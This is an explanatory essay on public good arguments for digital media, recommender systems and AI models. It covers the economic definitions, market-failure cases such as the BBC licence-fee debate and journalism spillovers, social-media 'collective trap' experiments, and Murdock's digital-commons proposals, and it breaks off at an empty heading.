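# Public good arguments for digital media, recommender systems and AI models

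## What "public good" means in this literature

Writers who make public good arguments for digital media claim that online platforms, the software that ranks what people see on them and, more recently, AI models matter to everyone in a way that ordinary commercial products do not. They conclude that public bodies should fund, run or regulate these systems. Some of their arguments come from economics, where "public good" is a technical term. Others come from the study of broadcasting, the law on utilities such as water and electricity, and research on resources that communities share. The phrase has different meanings in these fields, and some of the disagreements between writers are about which meaning to use.

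The claim that such a literature exists comes from two papers on recommender systems, which pick films, songs or posts for each user. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) places itself in a "growing body of scholarship" that develops "public good" rationales for digital media and machine learning. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper by the same two computer scientists and two media scholars, repeats the claim.

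They cite seven works in support. The oldest is Murdock's *Building the Digital Commons* (2004), a lecture whose title was used for a book chapter a year later. Hallvard Moe's *Dissemination and Dialogue in the Public Sphere* (2008) argues for public service media online, and Mark Andrejevic's *Public Service Media Utilities* (2013) discusses search engines and social networks as public goods. Georgina Born wrote *Principles of Public Service for the 21st Century* and *Taking the Principles of Public Service Media into the Digital Ecology* for a 2018 collection on the future of public service television. Hilde Van den Bulck and Moe published *Public Service Media, Universality and Personalisation through Algorithms* (2018). The most recent work is *The Public Service Media and Public Service Internet Manifesto* (2021), a book that Fuchs and Unterberger edited around a manifesto.

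All seven appeared in media journals or in books about public service media, and none in an economics journal. The group of writers is also small. Born co-wrote both recommender papers and wrote two of the seven works they cite, and Moe contributed to two more. None of this counts against the arguments, but readers who learned the term "public good" in an economics course should expect it to mean something different here.

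### The economic definition

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it does not reduce what is left for others (it is non-rival) and it is hard for the supplier to keep people who do not pay from using it (it is non-excludable). Street lighting is a standard example.

Paul Samuelson expressed non-rivalry mathematically in a 1954 paper. For a private good such as bread, the total quantity X is the sum of what each person consumes, so X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. For what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, each person consumes the whole amount, so X = xᵢ for every person i. If ten villagers share ten loaves equally, each gets one loaf, but all of them can listen to the same ten hours of radio.

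That equation does not include payment. The second property, non-excludability, came from Richard Musgrave, an economist of public finance, although textbooks tend to credit Samuelson with both. *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the Crystallization of the Standard Rationale for Public Goods* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2017) traces the history through the two men's papers and letters. Musgrave had described what economists now call free riding in a 1939 footnote. When many people pay for a shared service, any one of them can contribute less without visibly shrinking it, but the service does shrink if they all reason this way. He set out non-rivalry and non-excludability as separate criteria in a paper he gave in 1966 and published in 1969. The familiar four-way table first appeared in a 1973 textbook he wrote with his wife, Peggy Musgrave.

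Musgrave and Samuelson disagreed for years about which property mattered more. Musgrave thought it was exclusion. He pointed out that people at a circus enjoy the show together, but the market can still supply circuses because a ticket booth keeps out those who have not paid. Samuelson answered with the example of radio in comments on a draft of Musgrave's book. Even if someone found a way to learn when people were listening and charge them for it, the charge would deter some of them from an extra hour of listening that cost society nothing. By 1971 Musgrave agreed, writing of such cases that "we would not wish to apply exclusion even if we could".

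This old dispute matters for digital media because technology keeps changing how easily people can be excluded. Encryption, passwords and paywalls have made it easy to shut people out of things that once reached anyone with an aerial. The decoder box badly weakened the case for public provision of television if that case rests on the difficulty of exclusion, but made no difference if it rests on non-rivalry, since one more viewer still costs nothing. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, from a free online textbook, follows Samuelson in treating non-rivalry as the primary characteristic, and it calls "excludable public goods" what others call club goods. The stricter usage, which requires both properties, is at least as common and has the advantage of distinguishing a free broadcast from a subscription channel.

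### Where digital things fall in the table

On the stricter usage, the two properties give four kinds of good.

| | Supplier can easily shut out non-payers | Supplier cannot easily shut out non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private goods: bread, clothes, an hour of computing time | Common-pool resources: fish in the open ocean |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club goods: a paywalled article, a social network with accounts, a platform's recommender system, model weights that a company keeps private | Public goods: street lighting, a free-to-air broadcast, model weights that anyone can download |

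Sources disagree on how to classify even broadcasting, the oldest example. The political scientist Margaret McKean counts television broadcasts as pure public goods, along with defence and lighthouse beams. CORE Econ lists broadcasting with streaming, online journalism and open-source software as goods from which people can be excluded, whether or not anyone actually excludes them. McKean's classification fits an unencrypted signal, while CORE Econ's fits the technology in general.

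A paywalled article is non-rival because serving another reader costs the newspaper almost nothing, and excludable because the publisher chose to put it behind a paywall. A social network is also excludable, since the operator can refuse or close an account. A new member usually takes nothing from the others and may well make the service more useful to them, a benefit that the term "non-rival" does not capture.

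A recommender system is harder to classify because its method, running system and output have different properties. Any number of services can use the method without depleting it. The working system runs on the operator's servers, and the operator controls access. For the people who make the films and songs, the list it produces is strictly rival, since only one item can have the top position. Model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training that determine its responses, raise a similar difficulty. Copies of the file are non-rival, but running it takes computing power that nobody else can use at the same moment. How far AI models fit the economic definition therefore depends a good deal on whether one means the file or the running model.

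Goods therefore fit these cells to varying degrees. James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the orthodox definition highly restrictive because it requires a pure public good to be equally available to every member of a community. Most goods do not meet that standard. A road is non-rival until it fills with cars, and a website is non-rival until its servers are overloaded. Kaul and Mendoza (2003), in *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods*, go further and treat many goods as social constructs, often made public or private by deliberate policy. For example, copyright law makes a poem excludable, but a licence that permits free copying removes most of that excludability. A sentence such as "search is a public good" may therefore be a description of how search works today or a proposal for how to arrange it, and writers do not always make clear which they mean.

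### The civic sense

Outside economics, political writers usually speak of *the* public good rather than *a* public good. They mean what benefits a political community as a whole, whatever the economic properties of the thing provided. Simons and Ghosh (2020), in *Utilities for Democracy*, use the phrase this way when they argue that companies which shape citizens' common life "should be held accountable to the public good". They regard the algorithms of Facebook and Google as part of the infrastructure of the public sphere, where citizens inform themselves, argue and reach decisions together. This argument would hold even if both services were rival and excludable.

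The choice between "a" and "the" is not a reliable guide to which sense of "public good" a writer means, though. Murdock's *Broadcasting and the Commons* (2007) describes three "cultural economies": commodities go with markets, prices and consumers; gifts with networks and reciprocity; and public goods with nations, taxes and citizens. Murdock uses the economist's plural, but classifies goods by who pays for them and in what capacity people receive them. McKean warns against conflating such questions, because the type of good, the type of right and the type of owner can vary separately. A legislature, for example, is a public body but keeps the public out of its members' offices. Ferraro and colleagues also use the civic sense, since they argue from democracy and citizenship, not from rivalry or exclusion.

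Whether something is a public good in the economic sense is separate from whether it benefits the public. Suppose a town's radio station broadcasts invented rumours about the water supply. The broadcast is a public good because people willingly listen, one person's listening leaves no less for others, and the station cannot keep anyone with a receiver from tuning in. It still only harms the town. Now suppose the town's newspaper publishes an accurate investigation into a contaminated reservoir, and the council repairs the pipes. The investigation is a club good because only subscribers can read it, but it clearly benefits the public.

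### Externalities, merit goods and the commons

An economist can describe the newspaper example in terms of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in a transaction. Households that never subscribed now drink cleaner water, which is an external benefit. The rumours also have externalities, all of them costs. CORE Econ notes that every problem connected with public goods can be described this way, as a case of someone deciding without counting the full effects on others. A large part of the civic case for good journalism can therefore be made in economic terms, provided somebody can show that the spillovers exist and estimate their size.

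Some public good arguments for media do not fit the economic definition of a public good. Public broadcasters have long put on documentaries, concerts and minority-language programmes that many viewers would not have chosen, and they claim that this partly benefits those same viewers. Musgrave's term for such a good is a merit good, one that people are thought to consume too little of, judged by their own interest or society's. His early examples were free hospitals for the poor and subsidised housing, and his later list included museums and elementary education. The market could supply all of these, but consumers spend their money on other things, and the purpose of public spending, he wrote in 1959, is then "to correct individual choice".

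Desmarais-Tremblay argues in *A genealogy of the concept of merit wants* that Musgrave invented the category because the narrow definition of public goods had left out responsibilities that many economists had long assigned to the state. Colleagues disliked the concept from the start. The welfare economics of the time took people's own preferences as the only measure of what was good for them, and Buchanan rejected merit wants on those grounds. Charles McLure, once Musgrave's doctoral student, concluded that they might exist but "have no place in Musgrave's normative system". This objection is serious for media policy because an argument that a platform should show people material they would not choose is often a merit good argument, even if its author calls it something else. Anyone making such an argument has to explain who should correct people's choices. One possible answer is that voters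 may sensibly support, as citizens, things they neglect as consumers, but this relies on democratic theory rather than the economics of rivalry.

The last of the neighbouring terms is the commons, a way of governing a resource in which a community shares it, maintains it and sets the rules for its use. It is easy to confuse with the common-pool resource in the table, which is a kind of good that is rival and hard to keep people away from. The usual model of a commons is English common land, where people other than the owners held legal rights to graze animals or gather wood. CORE Econ gives an estimate that common land covered about 35% of England in the late fifteenth century and covers about 3% now. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can often keep shared resources from ruin through shared norms and agreed rules, without selling them off.

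A digital commons applies the same arrangement to online resources such as Wikipedia or open-source software. Unlike grazing, which can ruin a pasture, reading an encyclopaedia does not use it up. The threats to a digital commons are a shortage of people to maintain it and enclosure, when someone restricts access to what had been open. Murdock gives economic and cultural enclosure as a reason to think of broadcasting as a commons. A commons also need not involve the state, unlike most proposals in the public service tradition.

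### Recommender systems and public service media

A recommender system chooses items from a catalogue and orders them for each user. The term covers both the software and the people and rules around it, since somebody decides what enters the catalogue and what counts as a good result. In a typical design, the software learns from records of what users have watched, clicked or rated, predicts how relevant each remaining item is to a particular user, and sorts by that prediction. This is called personalisation. Developers then test the ordering against the user's actual choices. Precision is the share of recommended items that the user turned out to want. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, also takes account of position. In a common form, a relevant item at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), so first place is worth 1 and third place is worth one half, and the developer divides the total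 by the score of a perfect ordering. Once a system is live, its operator tracks clicks and consumption. Ferraro and colleagues observe that such measures appeal to commercial services because they are associated with retention, subscriptions and revenue.

Developers calculate these scores for each user and then average them. Two systems could earn the same average even if one gave every user different films and the other gave them many films in common. Ferraro and colleagues proposed a metric called commonality to capture this difference. It measures how far every user of a system becomes familiar with the same chosen categories of content.

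Ferraro and colleagues took the idea from public service media, which are broadcasters and online services that have a public mission, usually receive public funding, and are meant to be independent of government. Examples include the British, Canadian and Australian Broadcasting Corporations, and most European countries have their own. People often mistake them for state media, but they have rules that are supposed to protect editors from ministers while keeping them accountable to the public. Ferraro and colleagues grant that this independence can be fragile. The central principles include diversity and universality, which means reaching everyone with a full range of content and some shared experience. Both are supposed to serve cultural citizenship, which is the right of groups to be seen and heard in a shared culture and the ability of everyone to take part in it. Personalisation is hard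 to reconcile with the shared experience that universality calls for. These ideas have shaped British media policy since the creation of the BBC in 1922, but Jay (2023), in *A 'Public Service Internet'*, judges that they have never fully moved beyond broadcasting or supplied a model for the internet.

### The positions and what divides them

Writers who think the present arrangement is flawed disagree about the remedy. Economists who reason from market failure look for goods that private suppliers will underprovide, and they may ask only for a subsidy. Scholars in the public service tradition want public institutions to build their own platforms. Simons and Ghosh would leave Facebook and Google in private hands under public utility regulation, which places special duties, such as fair access and non-discrimination, on firms that supply essential infrastructure. More recently, others have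 called for public AI, meaning models or computing that public bodies fund, provide and govern for general access. Opponents of all these proposals reply that competition serves users better, or that a government with influence over what people see is more dangerous than a company with the same influence.

Part of the dispute is over facts, namely whether markets supply too little good journalism and culture online, whether public bodies would do better, and whether seeing more varied material makes people better informed or more tolerant. The rest is over who should have the authority to choose, since any system that promotes some content for the good of all needs someone to choose it. Consumers, editors, regulators and elected governments would choose differently and answer to different people for their mistakes.

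## The economic case from market failure

Economists who argue for public support of media usually start from what people would be willing to pay. They argue that a market can fail to reflect the total value people place on a service, so that a service worth more than it costs is never produced or reaches too few people. This argument does not require claiming that anyone has poor taste or neglects a civic duty.

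### Samuelson's condition

With a private good such as bread, each person buys loaves until another one is not worth the price. If the price equals the cost of baking a loaf, people end up with the right amount. This does not work for a non-rival good, because one more unit benefits everybody at once. Samuelson's 1954 paper gives the condition that applies instead. A community should keep adding to the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

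MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MBᵢ is the most that person i would give up for one more unit. If three villagers value an extra hour of radio at £5, £3 and £1, the hour is worth producing at any cost up to £9, although no villager would pay more than £5 for it.

Applying the condition requires knowing how much each person benefits, and asking people is unreliable. A villager who expects to be billed in proportion to her answer has a reason to understate her benefit, while one who expects others to pay has a reason to exaggerate it. Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson concluded neither markets nor voluntary contributions could overcome this problem. Samuelson did not offer a method that would. Funding the good through a market also means charging a price, which keeps some people from using it.

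### An investigation and its price

Suppose a local newspaper could investigate the safety of a town's water supply. The report would be worth £6 to each of 10,000 residents and £1 to each of another 40,000, so its total value is £100,000. Once the report is online, serving an extra reader costs the newspaper nothing. The most it can earn from a single price is £60,000, by charging £6 and selling to 10,000 people. At £1 it would sell to all 50,000 but earn only £50,000.

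If the investigation costs £70,000, the newspaper will not do it, and the town goes without a report worth £30,000 more than its cost. If it costs £55,000, the newspaper charges £6, makes a profit of £5,000 and shuts out 40,000 people whom it could have served at no extra cost. They lose £40,000 of benefit, and nobody else gains it. Even a charity that only wanted to break even would have to charge £5.50 and shut out the same people, so greed is not the cause. If the charity charged £1, everyone would buy the report, but it would be £5,000 short of covering its costs.

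Charging people different prices would solve both problems. With a price of £6 for keen readers and £1 for the rest, the newspaper collects the full £100,000 and everyone can read the report. Student rates and introductory offers are rough versions of this. But the newspaper can't easily tell the groups apart, because a keen reader will take the £1 offer if she can. Each keen reader who does costs the newspaper £5, so it recovers the £70,000 cost of the investigation only if no more than 6,000 of the 10,000 keen readers get the lower price.

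Bundling can work even when the newspaper does not know which residents are keen on which reports. Suppose it plans five investigations like this one, each costing £70,000 and each with a different 10,000 keen readers. Every resident values one report at £6 and the other four at £1 each, or £10 for the set. A £10 subscription sells to all 50,000 residents and brings in £500,000, more than the total cost of £350,000. Sold separately, the five reports would bring in at most £300,000. But this depends on people having different tastes. If the same 10,000 people were keen on all five reports, they would value the set at £30 and everyone else would value it at £5. The newspaper could then earn no more than £300,000 from a single price for the set.

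### The dispute over subscription television

In the late 1950s the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, was deciding whether to permit subscription television, in which a station scrambles its signal and viewers pay to unscramble it. In a 1958 paper, Samuelson disagreed with people who thought that a descrambler turned a public good into a private one. His reason, which he also gave Musgrave about radio, was that a charge would turn away people who cost nothing to serve.

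Jora Minasian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, attacked this reasoning in *The Case of a Pure Public Good* (Minasian, 1963), a RAND paper that he developed into a 1964 article. He objected that Samuelson's rule takes the programmes as given. A station that broadcast only a constant beep would satisfy the rule as long as anyone could tune in free. Under the same rule, a second channel would be wasteful, since everyone could watch the first at no extra cost. Minasian thought it mattered more which programmes get made, and on free television that depended on what advertisers would pay. Networks were dropping programmes with 15 to 25 million viewers because a programme became profitable only at about 30 million. He suggested that viewers of the dropped programmes might well have paid ten cents each to keep them.

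In the newspaper example, Samuelson's argument concerns the 40,000 people excluded by the paywall, while Minasian asks whether the investigation would happen at all. If the newspaper gave the report away and advertisers paid 50p for each of the 50,000 readers, it would earn £25,000. That would not cover the £55,000 cost of the investigation, so the newspaper would drop the project. A £6 paywall is better than this outcome because it lets 10,000 people read a report that would not otherwise exist.

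Samuelson replied in 1964 that Minasian had "scandalously misinterpreted" him, because he had expressed no opinion on whether subscription television was better or worse than commercial television. Hammond agrees that Minasian misread Samuelson but finds the mistake understandable, since Samuelson's analysis seemed to be leading to a recommendation. Hammond also points out that both men thought the theory of public goods could not identify which goods a government ought to provide.

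James Buchanan tried to mediate in 1967 with a model of an island that receives a television signal from far away. Free viewing paid for by taxes could be efficient there, and so could a monopolist who charged each resident exactly what the signal was worth to them. Samuelson answered that such a monopolist "is just another name for God", since a real one would have to guess how much people valued the signal when they had every reason to hide it. This objection is probably weaker now that companies know far more about their customers than any broadcaster did in the 1960s. It also applies to governments, which have to decide how much tax-funded television to buy without a price to show what viewers want.

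The case for public provision therefore remains even when providers can exclude people who don't pay, because paywalls still shut out people who would benefit. The size of that loss depends on the market, and the theory does not settle whether there is too little programming or too much. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (1999), a theoretical paper last revised in 2005, finds that either can happen when advertisers pay for programmes. It also finds that letting broadcasters charge viewers may reduce the total benefit to society, a result it calls surprising.

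### Gavyn Davies's case for the BBC

Britain faced the same question when digital television made it practical to charge for each channel. Supporters of consumer choice, including the government's Peacock committee in 1986, wanted the BBC to move towards subscription. Gavyn Davies, an economist and the BBC's chairman until January 2004, defended the existing system in a lecture later that year. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, published the lecture with a reply by its own chairman, Lord Lipsey, as *The BBC and Public Value* (Davies and Lipsey, 2004).

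Davies accepted that the BBC should not exist in its present form unless the market was failing, and he listed four failures. Broadcasting is non-rival, so any charge excludes viewers who could have been served at no extra cost. It has externalities, as when people benefit from having better-informed neighbours. High fixed costs favour big companies and push the industry towards monopoly. Davies's example was the satellite broadcaster BSkyB, whose revenue had grown from nothing to £3 billion in just over a decade. Finally, viewers cannot appreciate demanding programmes until they have tried many of them, so they ask for too few. Davies thought the BBC should add to the commercial supply of popular programmes that also informed and educated, rather than make only programmes nobody else would.

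Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has used a similar list. It also argued that high-quality programming is a merit good, but called merit goods controversial and doubted whether they belonged in the theory of market failure. Davies also treated them separately, as a reason to ensure that poorer households got enough educational programming.

Davies valued the BBC using a pilot survey from January 2004 that asked households what they would pay for all of its services together. The licence fee, a compulsory charge on households with a television, was then £121 a year. About 17 million households valued the BBC at that much or more, and about 6 million valued it at less. The first group's gains exceeded the second group's losses by well over £2 billion a year. Davies estimated that a subscription BBC would raise the most money by charging about £170. At that price, 13 million households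 would subscribe and 10 million would go without. He calculated that national welfare would fall by about £0.5 billion a year as a result.

This last figure is weaker than it looks. The 13 million subscribers would each pay £49 more, or about £640 million in all, but that money would go to the BBC rather than be lost. The BBC would also stop collecting £121 from each of the other 10 million. Its income would fall from at most £2.8 billion to about £2.2 billion, and Davies's calculation doesn't account for the cheaper programmes that would presumably follow. The survey also asked people what they would pay without making them pay it, so viewers who wanted to keep the BBC had a reason to name a high price.

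Davies also applied Samuelson's reasoning to individual channels. BBC Four cost £1.75 per household a year, so it was worth having if households valued it at more than that on average. He was confident that they did but offered no measurement.

Lipsey supported the licence fee but thought this kind of argument would justify making too many things free. One more passenger on a plane about to take off costs almost nothing, as does one more copy of a computer program, yet nobody seriously proposes making all such things free. Somebody has to cover the total cost. If taxpayers do, the tax distorts their choices, and the licence fee was a harsh tax that took about a week's net earnings from someone on the minimum wage. Lipsey concluded that a society has to decide which non-rival goods are important enough to pay for collectively, and he ranked broadcasting below health and education. This is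 a good reply to an argument that relies on non-rivalry alone, but it is less effective for news, where much of the benefit may go to people who never watch or read it.

### The spillovers of journalism

Suppose now that the water investigation costs £120,000. Even a newspaper that could charge each resident exactly what the report was worth to them would collect only £100,000, so it would drop the project. But if publication would also embarrass the council into repairs that save residents £50,000 in medical bills and lost work, the investigation is worth £150,000 to the town and ought to go ahead. No pricing scheme can collect the extra £50,000, because residents get the cleaner water whether or not they buy the newspaper.

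James Hamilton tried to measure such benefits in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016) by tracing particular investigations through to changes in policy. He found that a dollar spent on a story could return hundreds of dollars to society. These stories had all led to reform, so the average investigation must return less. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker pointed out in *Media, Markets, and Democracy* (2002) that journalism also deters wrongdoing. This benefit is even harder to sell, because an official who turns down a bribe for fear of reporters leaves them with nothing to report. Victor Pickard argues in *Democracy without Journalism?* (2019) that advertising used to subsidise American news more or less by accident, and that the country needs a publicly funded media system now that the subsidy has gone.

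In September 2025 eleven economists, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, published an open letter calling journalism a "vital public good" that market forces alone cannot sustain (High-Level Panel on Public Interest Media, 2025). According to the panel, journalism exposes fraud, steadies financial markets and helps people make informed investments, so an investor can benefit from reporting that she never reads. The panel's statement, as quoted by the Indian news site The Quint, also compares public interest media to central banks, because both provide the confidence that the rest of the system needs.

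In their letter, the economists warned that generative AI could speed up campaigns of false information. The panel also complained, in a related text in the Mail & Guardian, *World's top economists call for huge investment in public interest media* (2025), that digital platforms and AI firms take too much of the value that the media create. A paywall protects an article but not the facts in it, which a chatbot can pass on once it has them. If 3,000 of the 10,000 keen readers in the example make do with a chatbot's summary, the newspaper's revenue at £6 falls to £42,000, and no single price can now cover the £55,000 cost of the investigation. The 3,000 readers then lose out too, because there is no report to summarise.

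The panel asked governments to fund independent media and to adopt an "information industrial policy" that would reward reliable sources. It described financial support as one of the most cost-effective ways to keep an economy accountable, but the letter gives no estimate of the return.

### Network effects and the collective trap

Social media users create externalities for each other. When someone joins a messaging service, everyone who wants to reach her benefits, but she considers only her own benefit when deciding whether to join. By itself, this network effect suggests that too few people will join. It also helps large services outcompete small ones. However, a growing network can harm people who stay outside it. If most students at a college arrange their social lives on Instagram, a student who doesn't use it will be left out, and she may join only to avoid that.

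Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both effects for TikTok and Instagram. In their model, u(1, X) is what a person gets from using a platform when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) is what the same person gets from staying off it. They set u(0, 0), the situation where nobody uses the platform, to zero. The payment someone would need to leave a free platform alone is then u(1, X) − u(0, X). This is how economists normally measure what a product is worth to its users, and it assumes that non-users lose nothing. The value to a user of the platform's existence is simply u(1, X). A user is in a trap when

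u(0, X) < u(1, X) < 0

For example, suppose being left out is as bad for a student as losing $30, and using the platform is as bad as losing $10. She would demand $20 to leave alone, which makes it look as if the platform benefits her, but she would pay $10 for everyone to leave together.

The researchers tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked users how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, narrowing each answer to a $20 range through a series of offers. A computer generated the actual offer, which students could receive only if their answers showed they would accept it, so anyone who exaggerated risked missing a payment they would have taken. The researchers then described a collective deactivation of all participating students at the same university, which they promised to carry out if they recruited two-thirds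 of the students there. The table gives the average answers. Its last row, which adds students who did not use the platform, comes from a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*.

| Four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| User leaves after the other participants have also been offered money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
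| All participants leave together, users' answers | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants leave together, with non-users' answers included | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is the ordinary network effect, since TikTok is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The negative value in the next row shows the trap. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence. Judging by the averages, a user is $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than on a campus where nobody has it. Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, a reason given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps to check whether students disliked technology companies in general or had misunderstood the questions. Students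 placed a clearly positive value on the existence of those apps, and only 5% preferred a world without them.

Some of the results are less certain than others. Many users refused to take part. In an early draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) reported that 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to hand over their account names, and that the main Instagram sample had only 25 non-users. Students also doubted that the collective deactivation would happen. In a revised draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) reported that students put its chance at about 45% for Instagram, although those who thought it more likely wanted the platforms gone even more. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% said yes, compared with the 60% whose answers about money implied that preference. The difference between how users valued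 leaving alone and leaving together is probably large enough to hold despite these problems, at least among students. The finding that the average user would pay to be rid of Instagram is much less certain, because the estimated amount is only $6.

*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, a related experiment by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, found that people valued other social apps much more highly if a US ban made everyone leave TikTok at once than if they left by themselves. A user may therefore think a rival platform is just as good and stay only because her friends have not moved.

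### Which remedy each failure supports

Spillovers that benefit outsiders are a reason for a subsidy. When the water investigation costs £120,000, a newspaper that charges a single price of £6 needs a grant of £60,000 to go ahead, but its paywall still shuts out 40,000 people. A grant of the full £120,000, on condition that access is free, would fund the investigation and let those people read it, but would cost taxpayers twice as much. In either case the council should not choose who gets the money, because it is the subject of the investigation. The High-Level Panel asked for strong safeguards against such government capture.

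None of this requires the government to own a newspaper or a broadcaster. The economist Francesco Forte argued in 1967 that Samuelson had produced a theory of public subsidy rather than public expenditure, because the money could go to a private firm. Samuelson replied that he had never meant to say who should produce public goods, only that an unregulated market could not be relied on to supply the right amount. Public provision therefore needs a further argument. Davies argued that good educational programming is hard to define precisely enough for a contract, so a regulator could not order it from commercial companies, whereas the BBC had long experience of making it. Lipsey had some sympathy with letting other producers compete for public money, partly because this would show whether the BBC's costs were reasonable. The value of both subsidy and public provision depends on whether publicly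 funded news replaces private news that people would have had anyway.

Economists usually propose competition law or price regulation to address monopoly, but these may do little about the collective trap. Bursztyn and colleagues say in their policy brief that splitting social media among more companies would not obviously help. Before intervening, a regulator would need to know how the benefits to other users compare with the harms to non-users, and which platforms people treat as substitutes.

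Harm to outsiders is normally a reason for a tax, but here a tax would shrink the network, which helps people who stay off the platform but makes it less useful to those who remain. In the student sample, a tax heavy enough to end all use would have left people better off on average. Bursztyn and colleagues still consider a shutdown unrealistic and probably undesirable, since many users value the platforms. They think their results most directly support rules against features that penalise people for staying away. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X does not let them see full threads. The brief also favours voluntary arrangements for groups to take breaks together, and some of its authors have a stake in that idea because they founded a company, Nomo, to organise such breaks.

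Public ownership would not remove the trap by itself. If students at a college made their plans on a publicly funded network, those who stayed off it would miss just as much, and a subsidy that attracted more users could leave them worse off. The platform's designers would have to leave out the features that penalise people for staying off it. They could do so more easily than a company funded by advertising, which gains users by making life harder for people who stay away.

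## The public service case for building public platforms

In the newspaper example, 40,000 residents would each pay only £1 for the report on their water supply. An economist counts that as £1 of benefit per resident, whether they cared little about the water or had little money to spare. Scholars in the public service tradition argue that, even where markets work well, a democracy owes all its citizens the information and culture they need to take part in common life, regardless of what they would pay for it. Several of them conclude that public institutions should build search engines and social networks as well as make programmes.

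### Murdock's five cultural rights

Radio became a mass medium after the First World War, as mass advertising and mass democracy were taking shape. Murdock (2004), in *Building the Digital Commons*, argues that broadcasters had to decide whether to address listeners as consumers who chose things for themselves or as citizens with a say in how everyone lived. He distinguishes a thin idea of citizenship, in which people follow current affairs and vote, from a thick one, in which they take part in every area of communal life, from street festivals to demonstrations. Both kinds of citizen need resources, and Murdock thinks people have as clear a claim to cultural resources as to material ones such as housing and health care.

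He lists five cultural rights: to information, knowledge, deliberation, representation and participation. Suppose a council plans to demolish a housing estate. The right to information means tenants can find out what the council and the developer intend to do. The right to knowledge gives them access to competing explanations of why the estate decayed and what each option would lead to. The right to deliberation requires a forum where people can test those explanations against the evidence. The right to representation means news and drama show the tenants as complicated people rather than stereotypes, and tenants can answer anyone who claims to speak for them. The right to participation means they can also make programmes themselves.

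These rights do not depend on a market failure. Even if all tenants could afford an excellent commercial newspaper, they would still have a right to reply when it misrepresented them.

Because of this list, Murdock also disagreed with the Peacock committee about what public money should pay for. The committee accepted that news, documentaries and critical programmes might need a subsidy if the BBC moved to subscription, but Murdock objected to leaving comedy and drama to the market. He argued that people who deliberate have to be willing to change their minds, and that to do so they need to imagine what it is like to be someone else. He returned to the point in a chapter of the 2021 book edited by Fuchs and Unterberger, using the example of *Small Axe*, five BBC films by Steve McQueen about London's West Indian community. He thought Netflix's *Bridgerton*, which cast black actors as Regency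 aristocrats, did little to help viewers understand Britain's imperial past. Murdock gives examples of what drama can do but does not measure whether viewers became more willing to listen to each other.

A list of rights does not show how much a country should spend on them, or who should do the work. A library could meet some of the tenants' needs, and a local newspaper with a grant others. Public broadcasters also had a poor record on representation and participation, by Murdock's own account. They let ordinary people on air mainly as game show contestants, applauding audiences or illustrations of social problems. From the mid-1960s, women's groups, gay groups and ethnic minorities demanded the right to speak for themselves. The BBC responded in 1973 with *Open Door*, which let groups ranging from black teachers to anti-immigration campaigners make their own programmes.

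### A digital commons with broadcasters at its centre

Murdock thought the internet could correct this record. In the 2004 lecture he proposed that public broadcasters become the central node of a digital commons, linking them with museums, libraries, universities and volunteer projects. He saw public broadcasting as a public good in the economic sense that also served the public good in the civic sense. Museums and libraries had always shared the civic aim, but their buildings limited how many people they could serve. Murdock argued that once their collections were online, they could become public goods "in the full sense for the first time".

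Murdock decides what belongs in the network by distinguishing between commodities, public goods and gifts. People own commodities individually, share access to public goods and create gifts together. A museum that puts its paintings online at taxpayers' expense provides a public good. A volunteer who writes an encyclopaedia entry makes a gift, and expects others to contribute in turn. Murdock wanted to combine the economies of public goods and gifts to counter the steady conversion of shared culture into commodities.

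Some critics replied that only self-organised groups, independent of both markets and states, can run a true commons. Murdock answers in the 2021 chapter that this view misreads history, since manorial courts settled disputes over the original English commons. Tony Ageh, who was in charge of developing the BBC's archive, proposed a similar "Digital Public Space" in speeches in 2012 and 2015, but he invited profit-making firms to build on it, which Murdock regards as a fundamental break with the idea of a commons.

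He gives practical reasons for putting a broadcaster at the centre. Television is already familiar to people who find computers intimidating. A popular programme gives a large audience the same starting point for discussion, and people who trust a broadcaster may follow its links to less familiar organisations. Some evidence for this comes from 2003, when the British government held a public debate on genetically modified crops. It opened an official website for comments, but researchers found that people used the BBC's science message board more than any other site.

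However, nobody connected that board with the public meetings or television programmes on the subject. Murdock sees the same missed opportunity in Britain's climate assembly of 2020, in which 108 members of the public weighed options for cutting emissions. Anyone could watch the expert presentations online, but the organisers made no concerted attempt to draw the wider public into the discussion. He suggests that broadcasters host similar assemblies on food, housing and transport, and let the audience deliberate online.

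One tool he recommends is Polis, a program that Taiwan has used in political decision-making. Users post statements, and others can agree, disagree or pass, but cannot reply, so they cannot insult each other in replies. The software groups people by their answers and gives more prominence to statements that win support across the groups. Audrey Tang, who pioneered its use in Taiwan, says that participants come to agree on most statements within three or four weeks. Tang is not a neutral judge, but Polis shows that a platform can rank contributions by something other than the attention they attract.

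### What the internet changes

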